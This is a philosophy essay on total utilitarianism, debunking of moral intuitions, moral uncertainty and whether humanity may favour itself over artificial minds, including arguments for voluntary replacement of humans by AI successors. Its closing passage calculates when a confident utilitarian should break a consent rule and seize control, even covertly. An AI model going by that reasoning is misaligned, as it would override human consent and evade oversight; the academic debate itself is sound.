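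Opponents of utilitarianism have appealed to shared intuitions for over a century. As Singer (2005) describes in *Ethics and Intuitions*, they present a situation in which the theory requires an act they judge wrong, and conclude that the theory is false. In Dostoyevsky's *The Karamazov Brothers*, Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would build a happy and peaceful world if it required torturing one small child, and Alyosha says no. H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who could stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. MacAskill's gamble is the equivalent case for large futures. A total utilitarian should take it even though it has a 90 percent chance of ending in extinction.

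John Rawls turned this pattern into a method. He proposed that we test a moral theory against our considered judgements and adjust both until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Scientists do something similar when they keep a good theory and set aside an odd measurement.

Singer thinks the comparison with science is mistaken. A scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory is supposed to guide what we do, so it could conflict with all our ordinary judgements and still be the best theory. He doesn't object to a version of Rawls's method that allows us to reject all those judgements, but he thinks such a version is nearly empty.

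### Many witnesses or one

A utilitarian might also be troubled by disagreement itself. If two equally careful people add up a bill and get different totals, neither should be confident until they have checked. Many philosophers who know the arguments for utilitarianism as well as the utilitarian does still reject it. Sidgwick thought that if he disagreed with someone who was no more likely to be mistaken than he was, he should be neutral, at least for a while. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, takes such disagreement as one reason for philosophers to be more sceptical and to work together more.

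How strong agreement is as evidence depends on where the opinions came from. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly. If they reach their answers independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all get their answer from the same source, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. If that source's answers have no connection to the truth, their agreement isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

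Some utilitarians argue that people have no good reason to hold many of the moral intuitions they share. This is called a debunking argument, and it doesn't try to show that the intuitions are false. Singer suggests that a moral intuition found in every culture may show only that humans share an evolutionary history.

### The debunking argument

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used such an argument to defend impartiality, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. It runs roughly as follows:

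1. Evolution explains why people give priority to themselves, their families and those who return favours.
2. Evolution would have produced these attitudes whether or not they were correct.
3. If a process like that explains an intuition, the intuition is not a reliable guide to what is true.
4. Evolution doesn't explain the belief that one individual's good matters as much as any other's.
5. So we should distrust our partial intuitions, but we can keep our belief in universal benevolence.

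The first premise has good support. People share more genes with their children than with their cousins, and genes that lead parents to favour their children are more likely to spread. Singer adds that a monkey who accepts grooming and doesn't return it is likely to be attacked, so a sense of fairness may be much older than humanity. He supports the fourth premise by arguing that selection between species is too slow and rare to have given people a love of mankind in general.

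Singer gives a similar explanation of our reactions to the trolley problem. For most of our evolutionary history, people could only kill each other at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or pushing. We therefore react strongly to the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge, but not to the thought of pulling a switch. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concludes that the two cases don't differ morally, and that the rational answer in both is to save the five. The thought that five deaths are worse than one may also be an intuition, but he considers it a rational one, like the axioms on which Sidgwick based utilitarianism.

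The psychologist Joshua Greene relies less on evolution. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he argues that automatic emotional responses work well only if genes, culture or personal experience have supplied the information they need. None of these could have done so for an unfamiliar problem, so it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our instincts about it to be reliable. For such problems, he argues, we should rely more on conscious reasoning, which he thinks favours consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

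This argument seems to apply better to the future of the galaxies than to trolley problems. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) rejects Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, and it is hard to say which problems count as unfamiliar. Pushing someone to his death is an old kind of act, but doing it to stop a trolley is new. Filling a star system with digital minds, though, is unfamiliar on any definition. Greene (2017) discusses a more optimistic view, that people acquire good moral intuitions through long learning, but nobody has had any practice with this case.

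But conscious reasoning needs premises, and we have no practice choosing them at the scale of galaxies either. A utilitarian who reasons about galaxies assumes that the last billion lives add as much value as the first. If we can't rely on our instincts at that scale, it isn't obvious why we should trust this assumption.

### What the experiments show

Greene and his colleagues had people answer moral dilemmas in a brain scanner. Dilemmas that involved close physical harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, while others produced more in areas associated with reasoning. In the close-harm dilemmas, people who approved of the harm took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer, and people who disapproved took 5.0. Singer took the difference as a sign that those who approved had used reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

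Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, found that this comparison was statistically invalid. The dilemmas included one about an architect who could push his unpleasant boss off a building, to which nearly everyone quickly said no. Suppose that 100 people answer an easy dilemma in 3 seconds each, and that 95 of them disapprove. They then answer a hard one in 7 seconds each and split evenly. The average times are

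$$\frac{5 \times 3 + 50 \times 7}{55} \approx 6.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{95 \times 3 + 50 \times 7}{145} \approx 4.4$$

seconds for approving and disapproving. Approval looks more than two seconds slower, although on each dilemma both answers took the same time. When Greene's team left out cases like the architect's, they found no reliable difference.

Berker raises other problems too. One brain area associated with emotion was more active when people gave consequentialist answers. And when five moral philosophers classified the dilemmas, a majority thought only 5 of the 19 close-harm cases offered a real choice between a consequentialist option and a deontological one.

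Better evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Caviola and Greene report that those with damage to an area that brings emotion into decisions are more likely to approve of pushing the man. But Berker points out that many such patients make disastrous choices in their own lives, so a utilitarian should hesitate to recommend thinking as they do. Greene, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, now accepts that the dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks emotion and reasoning compete, and that his theory needs revision but gets much right.

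The argument would be incomplete even with perfect data. Berker objects that emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters, and that we can't call an emotional response a sloppy shortcut unless we already know the right answers. He also thinks that consequentialist intuitions are probably products of evolution too.

He thinks a better argument is that our intuitions respond to factors that don't matter morally, such as physical force. But then the brain scans add very little to the argument, because we have to decide by moral reflection which factors matter. Caviola and Greene accept that this takes a value judgement, but think it is an easy one. If a friend phoned from the footbridge for advice, you wouldn't ask whether he would have to push the man or could use a trap door.

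That seems right, but it helps a utilitarian only a little. In the experiment described earlier, 41 percent of people still didn't approve of killing the man when a trap door replaced the pushing, and physical force can't explain their responses. Physical force also has no bearing on whether wild places matter in themselves, or whether a small, excellent civilisation is nearly as good as an enormous one.

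Insensitivity to numbers is easier to debunk, because people whose concern hardly grows with the numbers have probably failed to grasp the difference. But a person can object to total utilitarianism without making that mistake. For example, MacAskill's gamble involves a civilisation only 20 times as large as the alternative, a difference most people can grasp.

### Why pain seems bad

Guy Kahane thinks that utilitarians should avoid debunking arguments altogether. In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), he accepts for the sake of argument that evolution explains partiality and not impartiality, but replies that it also explains why we think suffering is bad. As Sharon Street points out, an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation undermines our reasons for favouring our children, it should also undermine our reasons for thinking that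 pain is bad.

Universal benevolence requires giving every $w_i$ in the utilitarian sum the same weight, but it doesn't determine what makes $w_i$ high or low. Without some belief about that, the sum has no content. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit this gap, and reply that if evolution explains why people believe each theory of well-being, no theory is worse off than the others. Kahane compares this reply to the situation of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they all believe he is great because they were brainwashed, they shouldn't go back to arguing about what makes him great.

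Some ideas of the good life, such as ascetic philosophy or celibate communion with God, might survive evolutionary debunking arguments because evolution is unlikely to have favoured them. A utilitarian could then try to maximise ascetic contemplation, but few utilitarians would want to.

Kahane's point is that any defense a utilitarian could give of the belief that pain is bad is also available for partiality. She could say that careful reasoning confirms the belief, whatever evolution did, or that the belief is more certain than any premise of a debunking argument. Parents could say the same about their duty to put their children first.

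A hedonist may be able to defend the belief that pain is bad against the evolutionary argument. She could say that we notice directly that pain is bad when we are in pain, rather than inferring it, and that nobody notices the special importance of their own children in quite that way. Kahane is doubtful, because being aware of pain and what it is like is not the same as being aware that it is objectively bad, and evolution could explain why we go from one to the other. I think the appeal to direct awareness is still her best reply, but it relies on a contested theory about pain and makes the evolutionary argument much less important.

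Giving up moral realism wouldn't save her argument either. If what is good depends on our attitudes, the evolutionary origin of those attitudes no longer gives us reason to doubt them, but that is as true of partiality as of the belief that pain is bad. Impartiality would also become harder to defend, since most people's attitudes are partial.

So debunking arguments give a utilitarian some reason to discount other people's intuitions, but not to ignore them. If she goes by the evidence, she should give some credence to other theories.

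Shared intuitions could be evidence against utilitarianism without human values having independent weight. People's intuitions would count because they might be right, and the considered intuitions of an alien or an AI could count for the same reason. If the intuition that wild places matter is right, they would still matter if everyone stopped caring about them.

### Ten percent

Suppose someone gives 10 percent credence to total utilitarianism and 90 percent to a bounded common-sense view, which holds that a good future for humanity achieves nearly everything worth achieving. She must choose between two futures. In the first, she converts everything within reach, including humans, into whatever produces the most well-being. In the second, she reserves 99.9 percent of resources for ordinary human aims, which we can assume are worth almost nothing by total utilitarian standards, and uses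 the remaining 0.1 percent as a utilitarian would.

| | Total view (10%) | Common-sense view (90%) | Raw expected value | Expected value when each view runs from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert everything | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Reserve 99.9 percent | 1,000 | 100 | 190 | 0.90 |

To find the raw expected value of a future, she multiplies its value on each view by her credence in that view and adds the results. Converting everything has an expected value of $0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$, while the reserve has $0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 0.9 \times 100 = 190$. By this measure, she should convert everything, even though she is 90 percent confident that this would be a catastrophe.

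Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord (2017) showed in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that this happens quite generally as the number of lives at stake grows. To see why, suppose that converting everything is worth $N$ on the total view and nothing on the other, while the reserve is worth nothing on the total view and 100 on the other. If her credence in the total view is $p$, she should convert everything when

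$$pN > 100(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, an $N$ above 900 is enough. If $p$ is one in a million, $N$ has to be about 100 million, still far below the $10^{38}$ simultaneous lives in Bostrom's estimate. Greaves and Ord found that large numbers also favour critical-level views, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some set level.

A utilitarian may not need to convince anyone that her theory is true. If people give it even a little credence and choose by raw expected value, they will act much as she would when the stakes are large enough. That may seem a good reason to doubt that people should choose by raw expected value.

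### Exchange rates

The calculation also assumes that one unit on the total view is worth the same as one unit on the common-sense view. Nothing in either theory tells us this. If we multiplied all the common-sense figures by 10,000, the theory would rank every option and every gamble exactly as before, but the reserve would be worth 900,100 and would easily win. (Multiplying by a constant can't help for ever, because a large enough $N$ would overtake it.)

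In the last column of the table, each theory's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, so we don't have to choose an exchange rate. Converting everything then gets 0.10, and the reserve gets 0.90. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord prefer a related approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They would use raw expected value when we can compare the theories' units, and otherwise rescale the theories so that the available options' scores have the same variance on each. With only two options, both kinds of scaling just favour whichever theory has more credence.

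A total utilitarian could protest that scaling throws away something her theory implies, namely that there is more to gain in a larger universe. Scaling from 0 to 1 can also change the result when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Imagine a third future, in which a tyrant torments everyone now alive and leaves the rest of the universe empty. It might be worth about 0 on the total view, which is used to larger numbers, but −9,900 on the common-sense view. The common-sense scale now runs from −9,900 to 100, so converting everything scores 0.99 on it and the reserve scores 1. The expected values become

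$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.991 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.001 + 0.9 \times 1 \approx 0.900$$

and converting everything wins, though neither view favours the tyrant.

### A small reserve

Both methods give a different answer if she can compromise. Following Shulman and Bostrom's example, suppose she reserves only 0.01 percent of resources for ordinary human aims. This future is worth 999,900 on the total view. Say it is still worth 95 on the common-sense view. Its raw expected value is

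$$0.1 \times 999{,}900 + 0.9 \times 95 = 100{,}075.5$$

which is slightly better than converting everything. If each theory runs from 0 to 1, it gets about 0.955, which beats the large reserve's 0.90.

Under raw expected value, however, a reserve for human aims would be justified only if its expected gain on the common-sense view exceeded its expected loss on the total view. If the total view has $10^{22}$ units at stake, one for each star, a reserve of 0.01 percent would take up $10^{18}$ units, which is far too much. A reserve worth 95 units on the common-sense view would be justified only if it took up fewer than $0.9 \times 95/0.1 = 855$ stars. That could still be plenty, since a common-sense utopia needs just one star, but the figure again depends on the exchange rate.

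Bostrom, working with Ord, suggested a third method, the moral parliament. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines that each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it, in this case 10 for the total view and 90 for the common-sense view. The delegates bargain before they vote. If the option with the most votes were certain to win, the total view's 10 delegates would have nothing to bargain with, so Bostrom has the delegates act as though each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

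Suppose that without a deal there is a 10 percent chance of converting everything and a 90 percent chance of the large reserve. The expected result is worth 100,900 on the total view and 90 on the common-sense view. The small reserve is better on both views, at 999,900 and 95, so every delegate has a reason to accept it. The common-sense delegates might hold out for more, because the total utilitarians would do better with 11 percent of the universe than with no deal. Bostrom's proposal doesn't determine exactly where the bargaining would end. The bargaining works much like moral trade between real people, except that she can do it even if nobody else is a utilitarian, and no one has to enforce the deal.

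A compromise requires little sacrifice only if the common-sense view is indifferent to what happens outside the reserve. If that view condemns turning distant galaxies into machinery for pleasure, it might value the small reserve at only 20. The small reserve would then score about 0.28 when each theory's values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the large reserve would win again. In the parliament, the common-sense delegates would refuse the deal.

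These methods protect moral theories in proportion to how plausible she finds them, so human values get no protection merely because humans hold them. A popular belief gets no delegates if she gives it no credence.

For the same reason, none of this changes what someone certain of total utilitarianism should do. With a credence of 100 percent, converting everything wins by 1,000,000 to 1,000 in raw expected value and by 1 to 0 after scaling, and every delegate in the parliament votes for it. At 99 percent, converting everything still has the higher raw expected value, but if each theory's scale runs from 0 to 1, the small reserve wins by about 0.999 to 0.990. Since so many careful people disagree with her, it is hard to see how she could justify having no doubt at all.

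## Whether humans may favour humanity

Moral uncertainty is a reason to protect human values only to the extent that they might be true. But someone could be sure that a future run by artificial minds would contain more well-being and still want humanity to keep its place in the world, simply because she is human. Most of the arguments about whether this preference is permissible come from a debate over the treatment of animals.

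### No view from the universe

Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He starts by arguing that nothing is important to the universe, because things matter only from somebody's point of view and the universe doesn't have one. In his view, people who despair because humans are tiny and short-lived make the same mistake as people who used to put humans at the centre of creation, since both assume that humans can be ranked on a cosmic scale of importance.

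If there is no such scale, someone who puts humans first need only say that human beings matter more to us, not that we rank high on it. When we hear that a fire has trapped people in a building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

Opponents call this attitude speciesism and think it needs a better reason. Singer, for example, argues that killing a human is especially serious because of qualities such as self-awareness and rationality, which make a being a person. Williams asks why those qualities should matter. If the answer is that we value them, the same reason supports favouring human beings, whom we also value. If the answer is that a world with such qualities is simply better, that again assumes a cosmic scale of value.

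Some utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take in happiness too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect her to want the planet destroyed. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams, arguing that an observer at all like us would be in such torment that the world's joys would be little consolation.

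A total utilitarian can agree with Singer, because she adds up well-being without assuming that anyone feels the total. She still has to say why the total matters if it doesn't matter to the universe. If she is a moral realist, she could say that suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whatever they care about. Grau points out that this wouldn't settle the dispute, since if such reasons exist, humans might also have one to care about humanity.

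### Which side are you on?

Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and kinder than we are and much better at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Or they might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams doubts that someone who rejects all partiality towards humans could confidently refuse, because she would have to suspect that her reluctance was another prejudice. He thinks the only question left to ask her is "Which side are you on?"

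Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal necessary. But if our removal were necessary, he thought we should accept it and not follow the instinct of "my tribe, right or wrong". In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer repeats his older comparison between bias towards our species and racism or sexism. A white racist could also say that white people matter more to him and that he isn't claiming anything about the universe. If Williams's reasoning excuses bias towards our species, it seems to excuse racism too.

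Williams thought favouring humanity works differently from racism. Racists who were challenged to justify themselves made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who defend human rights don't seem to need any further claim of that sort. Animals, unlike the victims of racism, also can't demand a justification, so the only question about them is how we should treat them.

These differences are real, but the second disappears when the other side can argue. Williams himself says that anyone who saw the aliens' arrival as just a question of how to treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. The same would be true of artificial minds that could object to our plans. Williams compares loyalty to humanity in such a case with the loyalty of a people, such as the Basques, who don't want a larger group to absorb them. Such loyalty can be decent or vicious, depending on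 what people do in its name. Singer's comparison therefore doesn't show that all partiality towards humans is wrong, but "they're one of us" isn't enough to justify a particular act of partiality.

Grau defends a moderate version of Williams's view. He accepts the case against factory farming, and he allows that an animal could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. He claims only that being human is one of the things that can matter morally, and he doesn't try to say how much it matters.

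At large scales, the amount is crucial. Suppose we multiply the well-being of humans by $k$ and leave everyone else's as it is. On Bostrom's figures, one star could support $10^{10}$ biological humans or $10^{25}$ simulated minds. If the lives are equally good, we should give the star to the humans only if

$$k \times 10^{10} > 10^{25}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k > 10^{15}$$

Someone who counted a human a thousand times as much as anyone else would still give the star to the simulated minds. Ordinary partiality makes no difference here if it only multiplies the weight given to each human. To protect humanity, it would have to take another form, such as a refusal to give up certain things however many minds would benefit.

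### Species or persons

It is also unclear whether species is what people care about. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a report of a lecture by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, gives his example of Superman. Superman belongs to another species, but nobody thinks he matters less than a human. Kagan concludes that most people are "personists", who give a higher status to persons than to other animals.

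Personism has trouble with humans who will never be rational or self-aware because of a severe disability. Kagan therefore suggests modal personism, which gives the higher status to any being that is a person or could have been one. Among other objections, McMahan argues in *On 'Modal Personism'* that extending the view to beings who could still become persons would have implausible implications about abortion and some animals.

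Neither version gives humans an advantage over artificial minds. A rational, self-aware AI is a person, so it would have the same high status as Superman. Personism may justify favouring a human over a chicken, but it gives no reason to prefer that humans rather than such AIs control the galaxies.

Kagan also criticised Singer's argument against speciesism, which rests on the principle that we should give equal consideration to like interests. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet presents the criticism as a dilemma. If "like interests" means interests of equal size, the principle is open to doubt, because many people think an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than the equal misery of a guilty one. If it means interests that are alike in every way that matters morally, the principle is hard to deny, but Singer would have to assume that species doesn't matter, which is what he set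 out to prove.

Jaquet thinks that speciesism is wrong for another reason. He argues that we shouldn't give unequal weight to the equal interests of two beings who differ only in a merely biological way, such as skin colour, and that species is a difference of this kind. (A person can be mistaken about this without being prejudiced. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends that much of Kagan's view, using a different argument.)

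Grau would deny that "human", in the sense he cares about, is a merely biological term. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagined that we discovered half of all people are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and Savulescu took this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with genes or chemistry.

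This is a good answer to Jaquet, but it weakens the case for excluding artificial minds. If silicon people would count as human because they share our life, then artificial minds who grew up among us might come to count too. Grau's view could justify suspicion of an AI that arrived as a stranger, but not clearly of every artificial mind.

### The species and the people in it

People who want to protect humanity may want the species to survive, or they may want the people now alive to go on living. Either could happen without the other. A few thousand colonists could carry on the species after everyone else had died, or everyone now alive could have a long and happy life and decide not to have children.

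*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares these aims. Barnett thinks making AI share human preferences is clearly valuable under either, since nearly everyone wants to stay alive. He rejects the wish to preserve the species for its own sake because it rules out in principle that a civilisation of AIs could be equally valuable. He also asks why anybody would care more about an abstract category than about individuals. He thinks extinction would be bad mainly because everyone would die. He adds that everyone now alive will die within several decades anyway unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing, and that extinction would not be far worse than that.

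Preserving the human species and helping people alive today require different policies, because advanced AI might cure ageing. In Barnett's example, delaying AI by 100 years lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cares most about the species would accept the delay, but someone who cares about existing people should refuse it. Nearly all of the eight billion people now alive would die before it ended, while the lower extinction risk would save only 80 million lives in expectation.

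Barnett thinks existing people might reasonably accept even a one in three chance of extinction in return for what AI could give them. He relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops being useful. A toy version shows why. Suppose that a person's life is worth 6 units to her at her present income, and $6 + \ln g$ units if AI makes her $g$ times as rich. If $p$ is the chance that AI kills her, she should accept the gamble when

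$$(1-p)(6 + \ln g) > 6$$

With $g = 20$, life after AI is worth about 9 units, so she should accept any risk below one in three. But if wealth could never raise the value of her life above 7 units, she should refuse any risk above one in seven, however rich she would become. If AI instead doubled the length of her life and did nothing else for her, her life would be worth 12 units, and she should accept any risk below one in two.

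These thresholds apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever, whereas a delay only postpones the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would have saved them all, a one-year delay would save more existing people than it would let die if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This leaves out the year's lost wealth and counts every death as equally bad. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would. He therefore disagrees with people who want a short pause mainly about how much safer it would make us, while his disagreement with anyone who would accept the 100-year delay is about values.

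### Keeping what exists

Someone might care less about the survival of *Homo sapiens* than about languages, music, science, friendships and other things that humans have made or begun. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* that we have a reason to keep particular valuable things like these that already exist, even if we could replace them with somewhat better ones.

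Suppose a museum could destroy a painting worth 10 units to make room for one worth 11. Someone who wants only to maximise value should make the exchange. Cohen would say that such a person doesn't value the painting itself, only the value it contains. People who love a painting, or a person, don't look for a replacement whenever something slightly better becomes available. Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a loss. He also didn't think we have any reason to preserve injustice, so on his view nobody would have to keep factory farming just because it is part of human culture.

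Total utilitarianism treats lives as Cohen thought we shouldn't treat paintings, as replaceable by something slightly better. If a life at welfare level 10 ends early and a life at level 11 takes its place, the total goes up, provided that nothing else changes. Cohen argues that valuing something involves more than wanting a larger total. His argument applies even if total utilitarianism is right about what makes a life go well.

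But Cohen's argument applies only to things that already exist. It gives us a reason to keep the Earth's cities, forests and traditions, and perhaps the human way of life, but no reason to fill empty galaxies with more of them. A future in which humans kept the solar system and other minds settled everything else could satisfy him completely.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after we die. Many people would find it hard to continue with cancer research or writing a book, even though their own lives would be no shorter. He gets a similar result by imagining that everyone has become infertile, so humanity slowly dies out without anyone dying early. Much of what we do seems worthwhile only if others will come after us. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally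 involves wanting it to last.

This gives living people a strong interest in having successors, but the successors may not have to be human. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could provide a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after ours. People's projects probably differ in how much they need humans to continue them. A mathematician might be glad for an AI to finish her proof, while someone who keeps up a religious tradition might see no point in machines performing the rites.

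### Stepping aside

Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial successors, even if nothing forces it to. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with any morally relevant quality that humans have, including consciousness, and that we could leave out our cruelty, irrationality and tendency to fall ill. He reasons that such beings could have far better lives than ours and might need fewer resources.

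Shiller relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice from us, not on total utilitarianism. Most people already accept that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by warming the climate. He argues that anyone who accepts this should accept his principle too, because our choices affect who will be born. Suppose one policy leads to a population with welfare at level 80, and another leads to different people with welfare at level 50. The second policy doesn't harm anyone in the second population, since they would otherwise never have existed. If choosing it is still wrong, the reason must be that it leads to worse lives. Shiller thinks we then have the same reason to choose level 80 when the ordinary course of events would lead to 50.

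He rejects forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he doesn't call for anyone's death. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to refuse replacement, and he accepts that people may have a right to children of their own.

Some critics might say that human weaknesses give life depth. Shiller answers that designers could give artificial beings whatever weaknesses are good for them. Others might say that medicine could remove our worst weaknesses, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build a new mind than to repair ours. He replies to those who value diversity that artificial beings could be far more varied than humans. He would also allow small communities of humans to remain if the species has value in itself. He thinks the only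 remaining reason to favour humanity is an attachment to our own kind, which is a well-known source of bias.

Cohen's argument is harder for Shiller to answer. Shiller looks for something valuable about humans that nothing could replace, and finds nothing important. But Cohen didn't think a thing has to be irreplaceable in that sense to be worth keeping. Even if a copy of a painting had every quality of the original, people could still have a reason to keep the original. Shiller could reply that the improvement from replacing humans would be large enough to outweigh this reason, and Cohen allowed for such cases.

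They would disagree more about their reasons than about what to do. Small human communities would preserve much of what exists, and if other stars are available, even a large human population would use only a tiny share of the resources. Shiller's case for extinction is strongest if humans and their successors must share one planet.

### Consent

Shiller's refusal to use force suggests another possible limit on utilitarians. Even if their theory is correct, they may have no right to impose it on people who reject it, since those people have their own moral views and would have to live with the result. Unlike an appeal to loyalty, this argument doesn't require anyone to prefer humans.

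Iason Gabriel made an argument of this kind about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He noted that even if we found the true moral theory, we might not be able to persuade everyone of it, and an AI that acted on it would impose it on those who disagreed. He therefore looked for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. These might be based on ideas that many cultures already support, such as human rights, on what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, or on a procedure for combining people's views, such as voting.

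Consent can't require everyone to agree, because a single person could then block any policy, including leaving things as they are. Using a fair procedure instead requires deciding who takes part. If only humans vote, they will probably favour humans, but if artificial minds can vote too, they may soon be the majority. Having people choose without knowing their own position doesn't avoid the problem. Harsanyi argued that people in that situation would choose whatever gives the highest average well-being. If they might turn out to be artificial minds, they could choose a world with very few humans. People who don't exist yet, and may never exist, can't take part.

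The rule is also controversial. Someone who believes that God commands her to convert the world, or that the suffering of animals is an emergency, may deny that she needs other people's agreement. Holding her to the rule imposes a moral view on her. Defenders could answer that letting her decide for everyone would be a greater imposition. That seems right for human societies, where each person's freedom depends on other people's restraint. It is less clear when the victims are animals, who have no say in the agreement.

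The argument from consent gives human values independent weight, since it protects people's moral views even when ignoring them would create more well-being. But it gives the same weight to the views of any other mind that has to live under the decision. If artificial minds already exist and don't want humans to rule them, they could make the same argument.

A total utilitarian can't accept such a rule for its own sake, but she can support it for its effects. People who have tried to force a moral theory on everyone else have often been mistaken, and even those who were right would have met resistance. If others follow the rule too, it also protects her from people who are just as certain of something false. Suppose a future that respects everyone's views would achieve 10 percent of the possible value. If she takes control, she will achieve 90 percent if her theory is correct and her plan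 works, and nothing otherwise. Let $q$ be the probability that both are true. She should respect the rule unless

$$0.9\,q > 0.1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

She has a good reason to keep to the rule if her chance of success is 5 percent, but a reason to break it if her chance is 20 percent, although she would still probably fail. Someone who thought that people have a right not to live under a theory they reject would refuse to break the rule in both cases.

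The calculation leaves out the harm of being known as someone who would break the rule. Others will cooperate more readily with a utilitarian who would never seize control, so she may do more good if she becomes someone who wouldn't consider it. But as with a moral trade that nobody can enforce, under her theory she should still break the rule if she could do so unnoticed and expected to do much more good that way.
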